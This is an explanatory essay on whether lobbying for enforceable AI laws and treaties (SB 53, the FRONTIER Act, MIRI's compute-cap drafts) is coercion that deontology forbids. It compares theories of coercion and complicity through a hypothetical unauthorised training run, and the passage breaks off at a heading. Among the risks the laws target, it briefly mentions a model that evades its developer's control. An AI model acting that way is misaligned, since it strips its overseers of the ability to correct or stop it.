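# Whether lobbying for enforceable AI regulation and treaties is coercion that deontology forbids

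## What are advocates of enforceable AI rules asking states to do?

Enforceable AI regulation means laws and treaties that limit how companies and countries may build artificial intelligence and penalize those that break the limits. Some of these laws are in force, but the strictest exist only as drafts. Advocates of the stricter ones mostly fear a catastrophe: AI-designed weapons, a system that its developers can no longer control or, at worst, human extinction. Such fears are common among AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

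These rules work by making people do things they would rather not do. If a company ignores the rules, officials can fine it, shut its data centre or prosecute its managers. Many people think it is wrong to force others in this way, even for a good end. This raises the question of whether it is also wrong to campaign for a law, knowing that the state will enforce it, even if the law would save lives.

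### The moral terms

Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. In the usual example, a surgeon could save five patients who need organs by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do this. Deontologists explain why with a constraint, a rule against treating people in a certain way.

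A constraint is absolute if nothing can override it. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A constraint is pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent") if it always counts against an act but can be overridden by strong enough reasons. On a pro tanto view, a surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but might be allowed to do so to save a city.

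Whether the constraint against coercion is absolute or pro tanto matters a great deal for AI, because the harm that people want to prevent is so large. An absolute constraint forbids coercion however large the catastrophe, while a pro tanto constraint can permit it, depending on how likely the catastrophe is and whether gentler means would prevent it.

Coercion is, roughly, making someone do or not do something by force or a credible threat, though theories differ on the exact conditions. Governments coerce people every day, and most people think it is permissible for at least some governments to do so. A state has legitimacy if it is morally permitted to make and enforce laws. States usually also claim political authority, a right to command that, on most accounts, creates a duty to obey. Someone can accept a state's legitimacy without accepting its authority. For example, a driver might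 accept that the police may fine him for running a red light on an empty road and still deny that he did anything wrong.

An advocate here is anyone who tries to get a law or treaty adopted by lobbying, campaigning, drafting or voting. The term covers both the head of an AI company who publishes an outline for legislation and a voter who picks a candidate because of it. Advocates' proposals differ widely, so a moral objection to the harshest may have little force against the mildest.

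### Disclosure laws with fines

The mildest measures let a company build what it likes if it tells the government and the public about the risks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

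The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by also requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they find. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million.

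The main proposal in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and it went to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, and the computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP.

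The heavier duties fall on developers that also have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly independent audit. They must also report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a company that withheld its framework for a year could owe $365 million. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, and Trahan's office cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of the kind of law it targets.

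### Inspectors, waiting periods and licences

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license inspectors, but companies would not need a licence to train a model. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would each have to hire a licensed inspection body and open their unredacted records to it at any time. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer that broke these rules would face the same penalty of $1 million a day.

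Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out principles for a federal law on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They cover risk assessments, testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Every frontier company would have to assess the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

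The speed limit would compel a company that had just finished a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one, though the company could use the model for other things in the meantime. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei has in mind a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if the others behave perfectly. This is the basic case for making AI rules enforceable rather than voluntary. It implies that the law must bind the companies that do not agree with it, because a rule that only willing companies follow would not remove the danger.

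A true licence would require a company to get approval before it starts training, which shifts the burden of proof to the company. A government that can only suspend a model must find a danger before it acts, and the company may carry on until then. Under a licence, the company must satisfy the government first, and must wait if the evidence is unclear. Someone who thinks people have a right to be left alone until they threaten others will object more to a licence than to a suspension, even if the penalties are the same. Approval in advance is a central feature of the treaty drafts described below.

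### Government power to stop a model

Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training if they pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is the most detailed text on what happens to a company that disobeys. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

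The process would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The company can ask for a hearing, in which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Except on constitutional claims, courts may not interfere with a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a company could be bound for several weeks before a court reviewed its case.

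The order binds the company's staff, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and helps the company defy it. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, anyone who disobeys the order can be fined up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Attorney General can ask a federal court in Washington for an injunction, which the court must grant on proof that someone has broken the order or is about to. A person who wilfully breaks the order, or gets someone else to, risks up to ten years in prison, whereas the penalties for failing to publish a document are only fines.

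Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The bill is meant to prevent much the same harm. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could stop only models that posed an imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under Anthropic's bill a federal court would decide whether to block a model, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade it. The court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not require the court to weigh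 the harm of not blocking the model. The evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

Hashim and the safety advocates he quotes consider these features weaknesses, and they are right if the aim is to stop a dangerous model quickly. Someone who distrusts state force could see a decent safeguard in the same bill, since an independent judge has to agree before the government can stop anybody.

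Neither bill is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Of two academics who spoke to Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

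### Export controls on chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. A government can therefore slow AI development abroad by forbidding its companies to export the chips. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, twice the maximum term in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

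Amodei would tighten these controls, and Stanton quotes him as asking for blocks on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and on Chinese remote access to data centres. Sellers, shippers and cloud companies face the threat of punishment. A Chinese laboratory that wanted the chips may face no penalty, even though nobody is allowed to sell to it. The controls are aimed at that laboratory, but it is less obvious that they coerce it, since refusing to trade with someone is usually different from threatening them.

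### A treaty with a compute cap

Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think he is badly wrong. They are concerned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to give such a system human values. If they are right, a licensing office would have no sound test to apply, and the only acceptable policy is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until someone solves the problem.

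Two draft treaties from MIRI would require states to restrict AI training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues published their version in November 2025. Both rest on a compute cap, which would make it illegal to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a system with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.

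For training runs between those two levels, the drafts differ slightly. Scher and colleagues simply require approval and monitoring. In the book's draft, a country must report the run to a new international agency before it begins, hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline indefinitely, subject to appeal. It can also order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. Of the passages described here, only the book's draft sets a separate limit, 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

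These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the cap would have forbidden both. The duties in the FRONTIER Act, the American bill, begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's cap, so a company could fall below the bill's threshold and still far exceed the cap.

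Hardware controls would apply at a smaller scale. Under the draft for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and according to the draft's commentary, individuals rarely own that many. At their full rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second each, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner just under the limit could therefore do a good deal of unmonitored training but would struggle to reach the 10²⁴ cap.

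Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger chip clusters and gather them into declared sites. The agency could then monitor the chips continuously with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off.

The book's draft also restricts research on making AI models more capable or cheaper to develop, training methods that run on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would class each activity as either controlled, meaning the government monitors it, or banned. The ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work in a restricted field. Scher and colleagues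 also want legal bans on some research, verified by methods that include interviews and whistleblowers.

For a deontologist, these research rules may be the most troubling part of the scheme. Unlike a compute cap, which applies to organisations with expensive machines, a publication ban restricts what individuals can do with their ideas. Monitoring could also continue after someone has changed jobs, even if they have broken no law. The book's commentary mentions an American precedent, the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons data. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, which might have tested whether the doctrine was constitutional.

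A treaty binds governments, and national police and courts would deal with private people. The draft treaty for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require every country that joins to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden training within its borders. Each country would also have to create penalties for restricted research that match the severity of the offence and are strong enough to deter. The draft names no fine or prison term, so the punishment would depend on the country. One definition would count heavily against an accused developer, because it treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

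If a country fails to enforce the treaty, the agency's council can require it to give up AI hardware and can call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows military action, even against states that have not joined. In the book's draft, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Scher and colleagues would instead start with only the United States and China and add others later. Most of the world's people would then live under limits that only two governments had agreed to, which makes the question of legitimacy harder.

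These texts are openly unfinished. The book's commentary describes the numbers as guesses and the whole draft as an illustration. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful technology and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The unauthorised training run

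To see how enforcement could work, suppose a country has joined a treaty like MIRI's and written the 10²⁴ FLOP cap into its own law, with the penalties from section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. A company there with 2,000 H100s starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without asking anyone. The run is about as large as the one that produced gpt-oss-120B. If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, the run will take ten weeks and pass the cap after about two. The managers believe their model is safe, they have threatened nobody, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

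An employee tips off the authorities, and the responsible ministry orders the company to stop. The company carries on, which can cost it $10 million a day. After twelve days it owes as much as $120 million, and it refuses to pay.

Officers then arrive to take the chips. Section 8 contains no power to do this, but the country has added one to meet its treaty duty to prevent such runs. Most of the staff let the officers through, but two engineers chain the doors of the machine hall and shove the officer who tries to cut the chain. The police arrest them both. They could spend up to ten years in prison for wilfully defying the order, and the shove is a separate offence.

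The company could have ended this at any stage by stopping the training run. Nobody at the ministry or the company knows whether the finished model would have been dangerous. An advocate elsewhere in the country spent two years writing to legislators in support of the cap and voted for the party that passed it. She has never met anyone from the company, and she reads about the arrests in the news.

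## Is enforcing a law coercion of the kind deontologists object to?

Few people would deny that the police coerced the two engineers who chained the doors. It is less clear that the ministry coerced anyone by ordering the company to stop, or that the legislature did by voting for the cap. Philosophers disagree about what counts as coercion, and a constraint against coercion applies only to acts that are coercive.

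### Pressure on the will

The modern debate began in 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick asked what must be true for one person, P, to coerce another, Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* slightly simplifies his answer to six conditions that must all hold. Suppose P is a government with a compute cap and Q is a company that wants to exceed it.

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some action. The government wants nobody to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
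2. P communicates a claim to Q. The government publishes the law.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to the action with something that makes it less desirable to Q than holding back. An illegal run costs up to $10 million a day.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not perform the action.
6. Part of Q's reason for holding back is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, counts seven conditions in Nozick's original account. The extra condition is that Q must believe that breaking the rule and suffering for it would be worse than complying, and P must believe that Q thinks so.

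On this account, the government coerces a company that drops a planned training run for fear of the fine. It does not coerce a company that never wanted a larger model, or one that stays under the cap purely out of respect for the law. Nor does it coerce a company that goes ahead anyway, since a threat that fails is only attempted coercion.

Nozick's account of coercion also excludes physical force. He wrote only about what Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls volitional coercion, which works through the victim's own choice. Kiener distinguishes this from physical coercion, which moves or confines someone's body. A man whom the police carry out of a building has not chosen to leave, so he has not been coerced in Nozick's sense.

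### The power to stop people

Scott Anderson thinks Nozick led philosophers away from an older and better idea of coercion. Writers from Aquinas to Kant mostly associated it with force, punishment and the power to impose decisions on people who resist. Anderson's "enforcement approach" revives that idea. On his account, someone coerces by using a large advantage in power to limit what another person can do. Killing, shackling and locking people up are the central cases, and a threat is another way of using the same power.

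He argues mainly that threats put pressure on people only when such an advantage already exists. Suppose Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. If Jones can lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith or call the police, he has little reason to pay. Nozick's conditions require Jones to find the threat credible, but they leave out the facts about power that would make it credible.

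Anderson also argues that pressure is too common to be what matters about coercion. Teachers put pressure on students by penalising late homework, and customers put pressure on shopkeepers by threatening to shop elsewhere. But people hardly feel pressure from some kinds of coercion. Few people in rich Western countries consider smoking opium, partly because their governments have used force to make it hard to get. Similarly, after a few years under a compute cap, engineers might plan smaller models from the start and rarely think about the penalty, but the state would still be keeping them below the cap.

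The export controls that Amodei wants to tighten are a borderline case under Anderson's test. Anderson counts a refusal to trade as coercive when one seller, or a group acting together, can shut someone out of goods needed for a wide range of activities. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the best chips is still free to do most other things, so the argument that it is coerced is weak. The argument is much stronger for the American exporter, who could go to prison for selling to the laboratory.

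### Worse off than what?

A threat and an offer can have the same form. A robber will hurt you unless you hand over your money, and a travel agent will give you a holiday only if you pay. The usual explanation of the difference is that the robber proposes to make you worse off than you would otherwise be. To apply this test, we need a baseline, a description of how things would otherwise go.

Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but people can "expect" something either because they predict it or because morality requires it. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every day and one morning promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would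 prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is a standard work, judges threats against a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a threat is coercive only if carrying it out would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

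On this account, the threat of a fine for an illegal training run is not coercive if the state may rightly impose the fine. A company that makes such a run would have no right to escape the fine, so the threat would leave it no worse off than it ought to be. Arguing that a compute cap is wrong because it is coercive would then be circular, since one would first have to show that the punishment is wrong.

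Many people find it hard to accept that a justified threat isn't coercive. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". The threat may be entirely justified, but it seems just as coercive as a robber's. Wertheimer and several others therefore accept that coercion can be justified. One way to fit this with a moral baseline is to ask whether the threatened act is of a kind that normally wrongs people. Jailing someone normally wrongs them, while paying them a reward does not, so a threat of jail counts as coercive even when the state has good enough reasons to make it. This seems the better use of "coercion", because it lets us ask whether a particular act of coercion is justified.

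### Edmundson's armed traveller

Edmundson (2005), in *First Force*, argues that a state needs no special excuse for threatening wrongdoers. A gunman who demands a traveller's money or his life acts wrongly unless he has an unusual justification. But if the traveller replies that he is armed too and will defend himself, few people see anything even presumptively wrong in that, or in travelling visibly armed in case robbers appear. Edmundson concludes that a state that threatens robbers with prison is like the traveller, not the gunman as people often assume, and is no more coercive by nature than people living without a state.

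One objection is that the managers in the training case, unlike robbers, have not used force first. Edmundson anticipates the libertarian view that the state may use force only in response to force, and replies with an example about property. A farmer plants apple trees, fences them off and tells a passing gatherer to stay out or be hit. The gatherer has threatened nobody, so the farmer uses force first. A strict ban on using force first would therefore rule out private property, and a ban loose enough to permit property may also permit many other first uses of force.

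An AI company's managers can hardly object to all force against people who have used none, because the company's claim to its own chips depends on police who will remove a harmless trespasser from the machine hall. They can still object to the use of force to enforce AI regulation.

Edmundson's comparison works best for laws against acts that are already plainly wrong. A compute cap forbids every training run above a certain size, including runs that would turn out harmless. A closer comparison would be a traveller who threatens anyone carrying a large sack because one of the sacks might hold a bomb. He may be right to, but he owes the people he threatens an explanation. Edmundson's examples do not settle whether a risky training run is itself a kind of attack, which is a question about the ethics of risk.

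### Hughes on laws without force

A state that may pass a law might still not be entitled to force people to obey it. Robert Hughes, in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce* (2013), imagines a society of very conscientious people with no police, fines or prisons. A legislature publishes rules about property, and courts settle honest disputes. Everyone has a moral duty to follow the rules, because a society needs one shared system and most people already follow this one. Hughes argues that this would still be a legal system, so the right to make a law does not automatically include a right to use force to uphold it.

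Enforcement needs its own justification because it will always hurt some innocent people. Even careful and honest courts sometimes punish people who did nothing illegal. Physical force adds a second injury. Someone who obeys a mistaken order to leave a place loses his right to be there, but if the police drag him out, they also violate his right not to be manhandled. Hughes thinks a state may use force only if this solves a problem that matters more than the wrongs it creates. In making that comparison, he considers not only the amount of harm but also who suffers from the mistakes, whether they carry the stigma of an official judgement, and that doing harm may be worse than allowing it.

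Real societies are not so conscientious. According to the Harvard Law Review's *How to Explain Things with Force*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer accepts that law without coercion is possible in theory but thinks coercion is everywhere in actual law. Hughes agrees that real governments may sometimes use force, but says each law needs its own evidence about how many people would comply without force and how much damage enforcement would do.

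AI rules could burden innocent people. Under the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, owners would have to switch off their chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, even though some of those owners would be doing nothing forbidden.

Hughes also discusses companies in fierce competition, much like AI developers. Suppose a government asks businesses to pay a tax but does not enforce it. An honest business could be ruined if its rivals didn't pay, so it may have no duty to pay unless it knows that they are paying. Forcing every business to pay would solve this, but Hughes points out that the government could instead publish each company's payments. Similarly, a government could publish how much computation each AI developer uses, so that no company would have to fear that its rivals were secretly ahead.

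This might be enough for disclosure laws, if one company's silence does limited damage. It suits a cap less well, because Amodei's concern is that a single defector could endanger everyone, whereas a tax that 90% of people pay still raises most of the money. A public register might identify the defector without stopping the run. If the danger is as large as advocates think, Hughes's own test supports force more strongly for a cap than for a reporting duty.

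### From an unpaid fine to a gun

Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) opens with the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke's point that even a fine is ultimately backed by force. Someone who does not pay taxes gets a fine, someone who does not pay the fine goes to jail, and "If you try to escape from jail, you'll be shot." The same chain could begin with a company that refuses to publish a safety framework under California's SB 53.

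Anderson would agree that a parking fine is coercive, even though it is usually small, because the city can keep increasing the penalties until the driver pays or can no longer drive. Without those later penalties, the fine would be little more than a request. A private club may charge its members more for breaking its rules, but it can do little to a member who does not mind being expelled.

The later steps in O'Rourke's chain are a good reason to call a law coercive from the start, because they show that the state has decided in advance not to let anyone win by holding out. But it does not follow that every law is violent, and most people who pay a fine never meet any violence. The guards in the chain shoot someone for escaping, and shooting people for unpaid taxes would be much worse. At each step the person can still comply, and a decent state uses no more force than that step requires.

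Morris (2011), in *State Coercion and Force*, rejects even the claim that states are coercive by definition. He argues that the authority a state claims comes before the force it uses, and that a legitimate state should need much less force than other states. In a note he warns that it is hard to show that any one consideration is decisive. If a hesitant buyer takes a car after the dealer adds a good stereo, the stereo was not necessarily what mattered most, since removing many other features would also have lost the sale. Likewise, people obey laws out of habit, respect and agreement as well as fear, so it would be arbitrary to say that only fear sustains the system. This is a fair answer to the claim that all law rests on violence. It helps less with the managers, because the state's authority did not move them and the state had only force left to use.

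Eliezer Yudkowsky once took O'Rourke's line to show that government is violence. He now thinks there is an important difference between banditry and lawful force, which in a well-run state is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can learn the rules and stay safe by following them.

Law cannot be non-coercive just because its force is predictable and avoidable, though this matters a great deal to anyone living under the rules. A gang that charges shopkeepers a fixed sum every month is also predictable, and the shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying. Yudkowsky says that avoidable force can be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. He also calls his proposed ban on further AI escalation "an invocation of force".

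### The training run, stage by stage

The accounts of Nozick and Anderson disagree about most of what happens in the case of the unauthorised run.

| Stage | Nozick | Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company stays under the cap | Coercion, if the rival wanted a larger run and gave it up partly for fear of the penalty | Coercion, even if the rival would have complied anyway |
| The ministry orders the run to stop and the company carries on | A failed attempt | Coercion, because the order draws on the state's power to stop the company |
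| The company refuses to pay $120 million in fines | Another failed attempt | Coercion, because the state can escalate |
| Officers come for the chips and most of the staff let them through | Coercion of the staff, if they wanted to resist but feared arrest; taking the chips is not coercion | Coercion of the staff and the company |
| The police arrest the two engineers | Physical force, which the account leaves out | A central case of coercion |
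| A court sends the engineers to prison | Mostly left out, although the threat of punishment for escaping can coerce them | A central case of coercion |

Nozick's account has the odd result that the state coerces the rival who obeys and the staff who step aside, but not the company it fines or the engineers it locks up. This is because Nozick and many of his followers were especially interested in the victim's choice. If a woman signs a contract at gunpoint, they want to know whether the signature binds her, and that question doesn't arise if she refuses to sign.

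Deontological constraints concern what one person does to another, so a robber has done something wrong even if the victim runs away. It would also be strange to object to the threat of handcuffs but not to their use. Kiener notes that many theorists drop the requirement that coercion succeed when they are not discussing consent or blame. Anderson's account is therefore the better guide to whether enforcement breaks a constraint. On that account, coercion begins when the state backs the cap with its power, long before any officer arrives to enforce it.

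On a moral baseline, whether a threat is coercive depends on what the company and its staff have a right to. If the state may stop the run and fine the company for it, threatening to do either is not coercive. The threat of prison could still be coercive, because ten years might be far too long a sentence for two people who chained a door, and would then leave them worse off than they ought to be.

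Edmundson's comparison with the traveller fits best just after the shove, when the police are responding to someone who has used force against an officer. The engineers would probably say that the officer used force first, by trying to cut the chain. Who is right depends on whether the state was entitled to the chips.

### What makes coercion wrong

One explanation comes from Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. Elinor Mason, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says that a coercer treats the victim as "an object to be manipulated" instead of as an agent. This fits the highway robber, who needs the traveller to get the money, better than it fits the seizure of the chips. The state only wants to stop what the managers are doing, and gets nothing out of them that it would have lacked if they had never existed. The Kantian objection is stronger if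 a judge gives the engineers a long sentence mainly to frighten other companies, since the state would then be using them as a warning.

Others object to coercion because it puts one person's will under another's control. Michael Garnett holds that this is bad for people even when nobody wrongs them. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers worry especially about power that someone can use arbitrarily, even if they rarely use it. On this view, the form of an AI rule matters as well as its severity. A company can find out in advance whether its training run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. But if an agency can extend its review of a smaller run indefinitely, as in the book's draft treaty, the company has to wait on officials' decisions, though the right to appeal reduces their power.

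On a third view, a threat is wrong when it would be wrong to carry it out. If the state may seize the chips, it may also threaten to seize them, so the objection to enforcement depends on what rights the company has. Blackmail is a problem for this view, because it is usually permissible to report a crime but wrong to demand money for keeping quiet about it. Some people also think it may be right to deter an attack by threatening a nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out.

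Most deontologists, however they explain the constraint against coercion, treat it as pro tanto, meaning that other moral considerations can outweigh it. An absolute ban would forbid threatening a kidnapper to make him release a child. It would also forbid enforcing the criminal law, which would leave people unprotected from private coercion. Even Kant, who would not allow a lie to a murderer, defended public coercion when it prevents someone from interfering with another person's freedom.

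A few philosophers hold that coercion is always wrong, but only because they define it that way. Cheyney Ryan, for example, includes the violation of a right or duty in the definition of coercion. Justified enforcement is then not coercion, so a ban on coercion cannot be used to determine whether a compute cap is justified. At the other extreme, some who define coercion without moral terms doubt that it is even pro tanto wrong. They regard it as a powerful tool that people easily abuse and that always deserves scrutiny.

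If the constraint is pro tanto, a state needs a good enough reason for each use of force, including a reason to think that gentler means would not work. Suppose the ministry could have ended the run by having the electricity company cut power to the data centre. Preventing a catastrophe might then justify cutting the power, but it would not justify sending officers to break down the door.

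## Is a person who asks for a law a party to the coercion that follows?

The advocate in the training-run case wrote letters to legislators and cast a vote. She never ordered the company to stop, and she had no power to fine it or arrest its engineers. She does not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion because she threatened nobody, and she lacked the power over others that Anderson's account requires.

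She could add that other people made every decision along the way. The legislators could have ignored her letters but chose to pass the cap, a minister chose to enforce it, and the officers could have resigned instead of cutting the chain. If they all acted freely, perhaps they alone are responsible for the coercion.

### Free choices in between

In a 1960s column in the Mises Institute's *Never a Dull Moment*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argues that anyone who acts on an inciter's advice is "solely responsible" for what he does. If a speaker urges a crowd to riot, only the rioters are responsible for the riot. By the same reasoning, someone who urges a legislature to pass an unjust law would not be responsible for the law.

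Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2009 that Rothbard did not apply this consistently. He quotes Rothbard as saying that a gang boss who orders his men to rob a bank takes part in the robbery. Rothbard needed this claim because he thought the state was a criminal gang, and most political leaders never personally attack anyone. Caplan argues that the boss's men have as much free will as the rioters do. One of his readers replied that an order, unlike a suggestion, carries a threat. This helps the advocate, whose worst threat to a legislator is withholding her vote. But a man who pays a killer makes no threat either, and few people would say he is innocent because the killer was free to refuse.

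Libertarians still disagree about incitement. *Causation and Responsibility* (Mortellaro, 2009) defends Rothbard's position against three other libertarian writers. Part of the dispute is about what the law should punish, which is a narrower question than what is wrong. In the passage on riots that Caplan quotes, Rothbard grants that urging people to riot might be immoral. So even if people have a right to lobby without going to jail, lobbying for a particular law could still be wrong.

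*Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) describes a more careful version from legal theory. According to H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Sanford Kadish, a person can make someone else's free choice more likely but cannot strictly cause it. Kadish thought the law therefore needs a separate doctrine of complicity to hold people who help criminals liable, since they did not cause the crime. A British statute of 1861 lets courts punish anyone who counsels or procures a serious offence as if they had committed it, and American federal law has a similar rule.

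Bazargan-Forward thinks even this gives too much weight to free choice. Suppose I want an innocent enemy dead and ask a friend to kill him, expecting a 60% chance that the friend will do it. Now suppose I instead build a machine to kill him, and it works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, Bazargan-Forward argues, I am liable on the same basis in both cases, even though the friend chose freely to kill him.

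This seems right, so an advocate cannot clear herself just by pointing out that legislators were free to say no. She is still in a much better position than the man with the obliging friend, because one letter is very unlikely to change a law. She also gave the legislators arguments they could check, whereas someone who hires a killer pays him not to ask questions. But a person who argues honestly for an unjust war can still help to start it.

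### Doing, enabling, soliciting and drafting

People can be involved in an arrest in several ways. The officer who puts on the handcuffs does the coercing. A firm that sells the ministry software for finding hidden training runs enables it. An advocate solicits it when she asks for a law that the police will have to enforce. A lawyer who drafts the clause on prison terms helps decide how much force the state will threaten.

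Lepora and Goodin's main distinction in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) is between co-principals and everyone else. Co-principals commit a wrong together, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone who is merely complicit makes a secondary contribution to another person's wrong. That contribution must be at least potentially causal, so approving of an arrest after reading about it in the news would not normally be enough.

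*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Reagle's summary of their book, gives the example of a bank robbery. The gunman, the lookout and the getaway driver are all co-principals because they share a plan and each carries out part of it. Someone who helps to plan the robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. A lawyer who drafts a penalty clause and leaves its enforcement to the police is in a similar position. If the clause is unjust, she is one of the people who planned the injustice.

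The advocate may have had a part in what the officers did even though she has never met them. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery in progress and a patrol car approaching. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbers get away without ever learning that she exists. A court could still convict her as an accessory.

### What makes the share larger?

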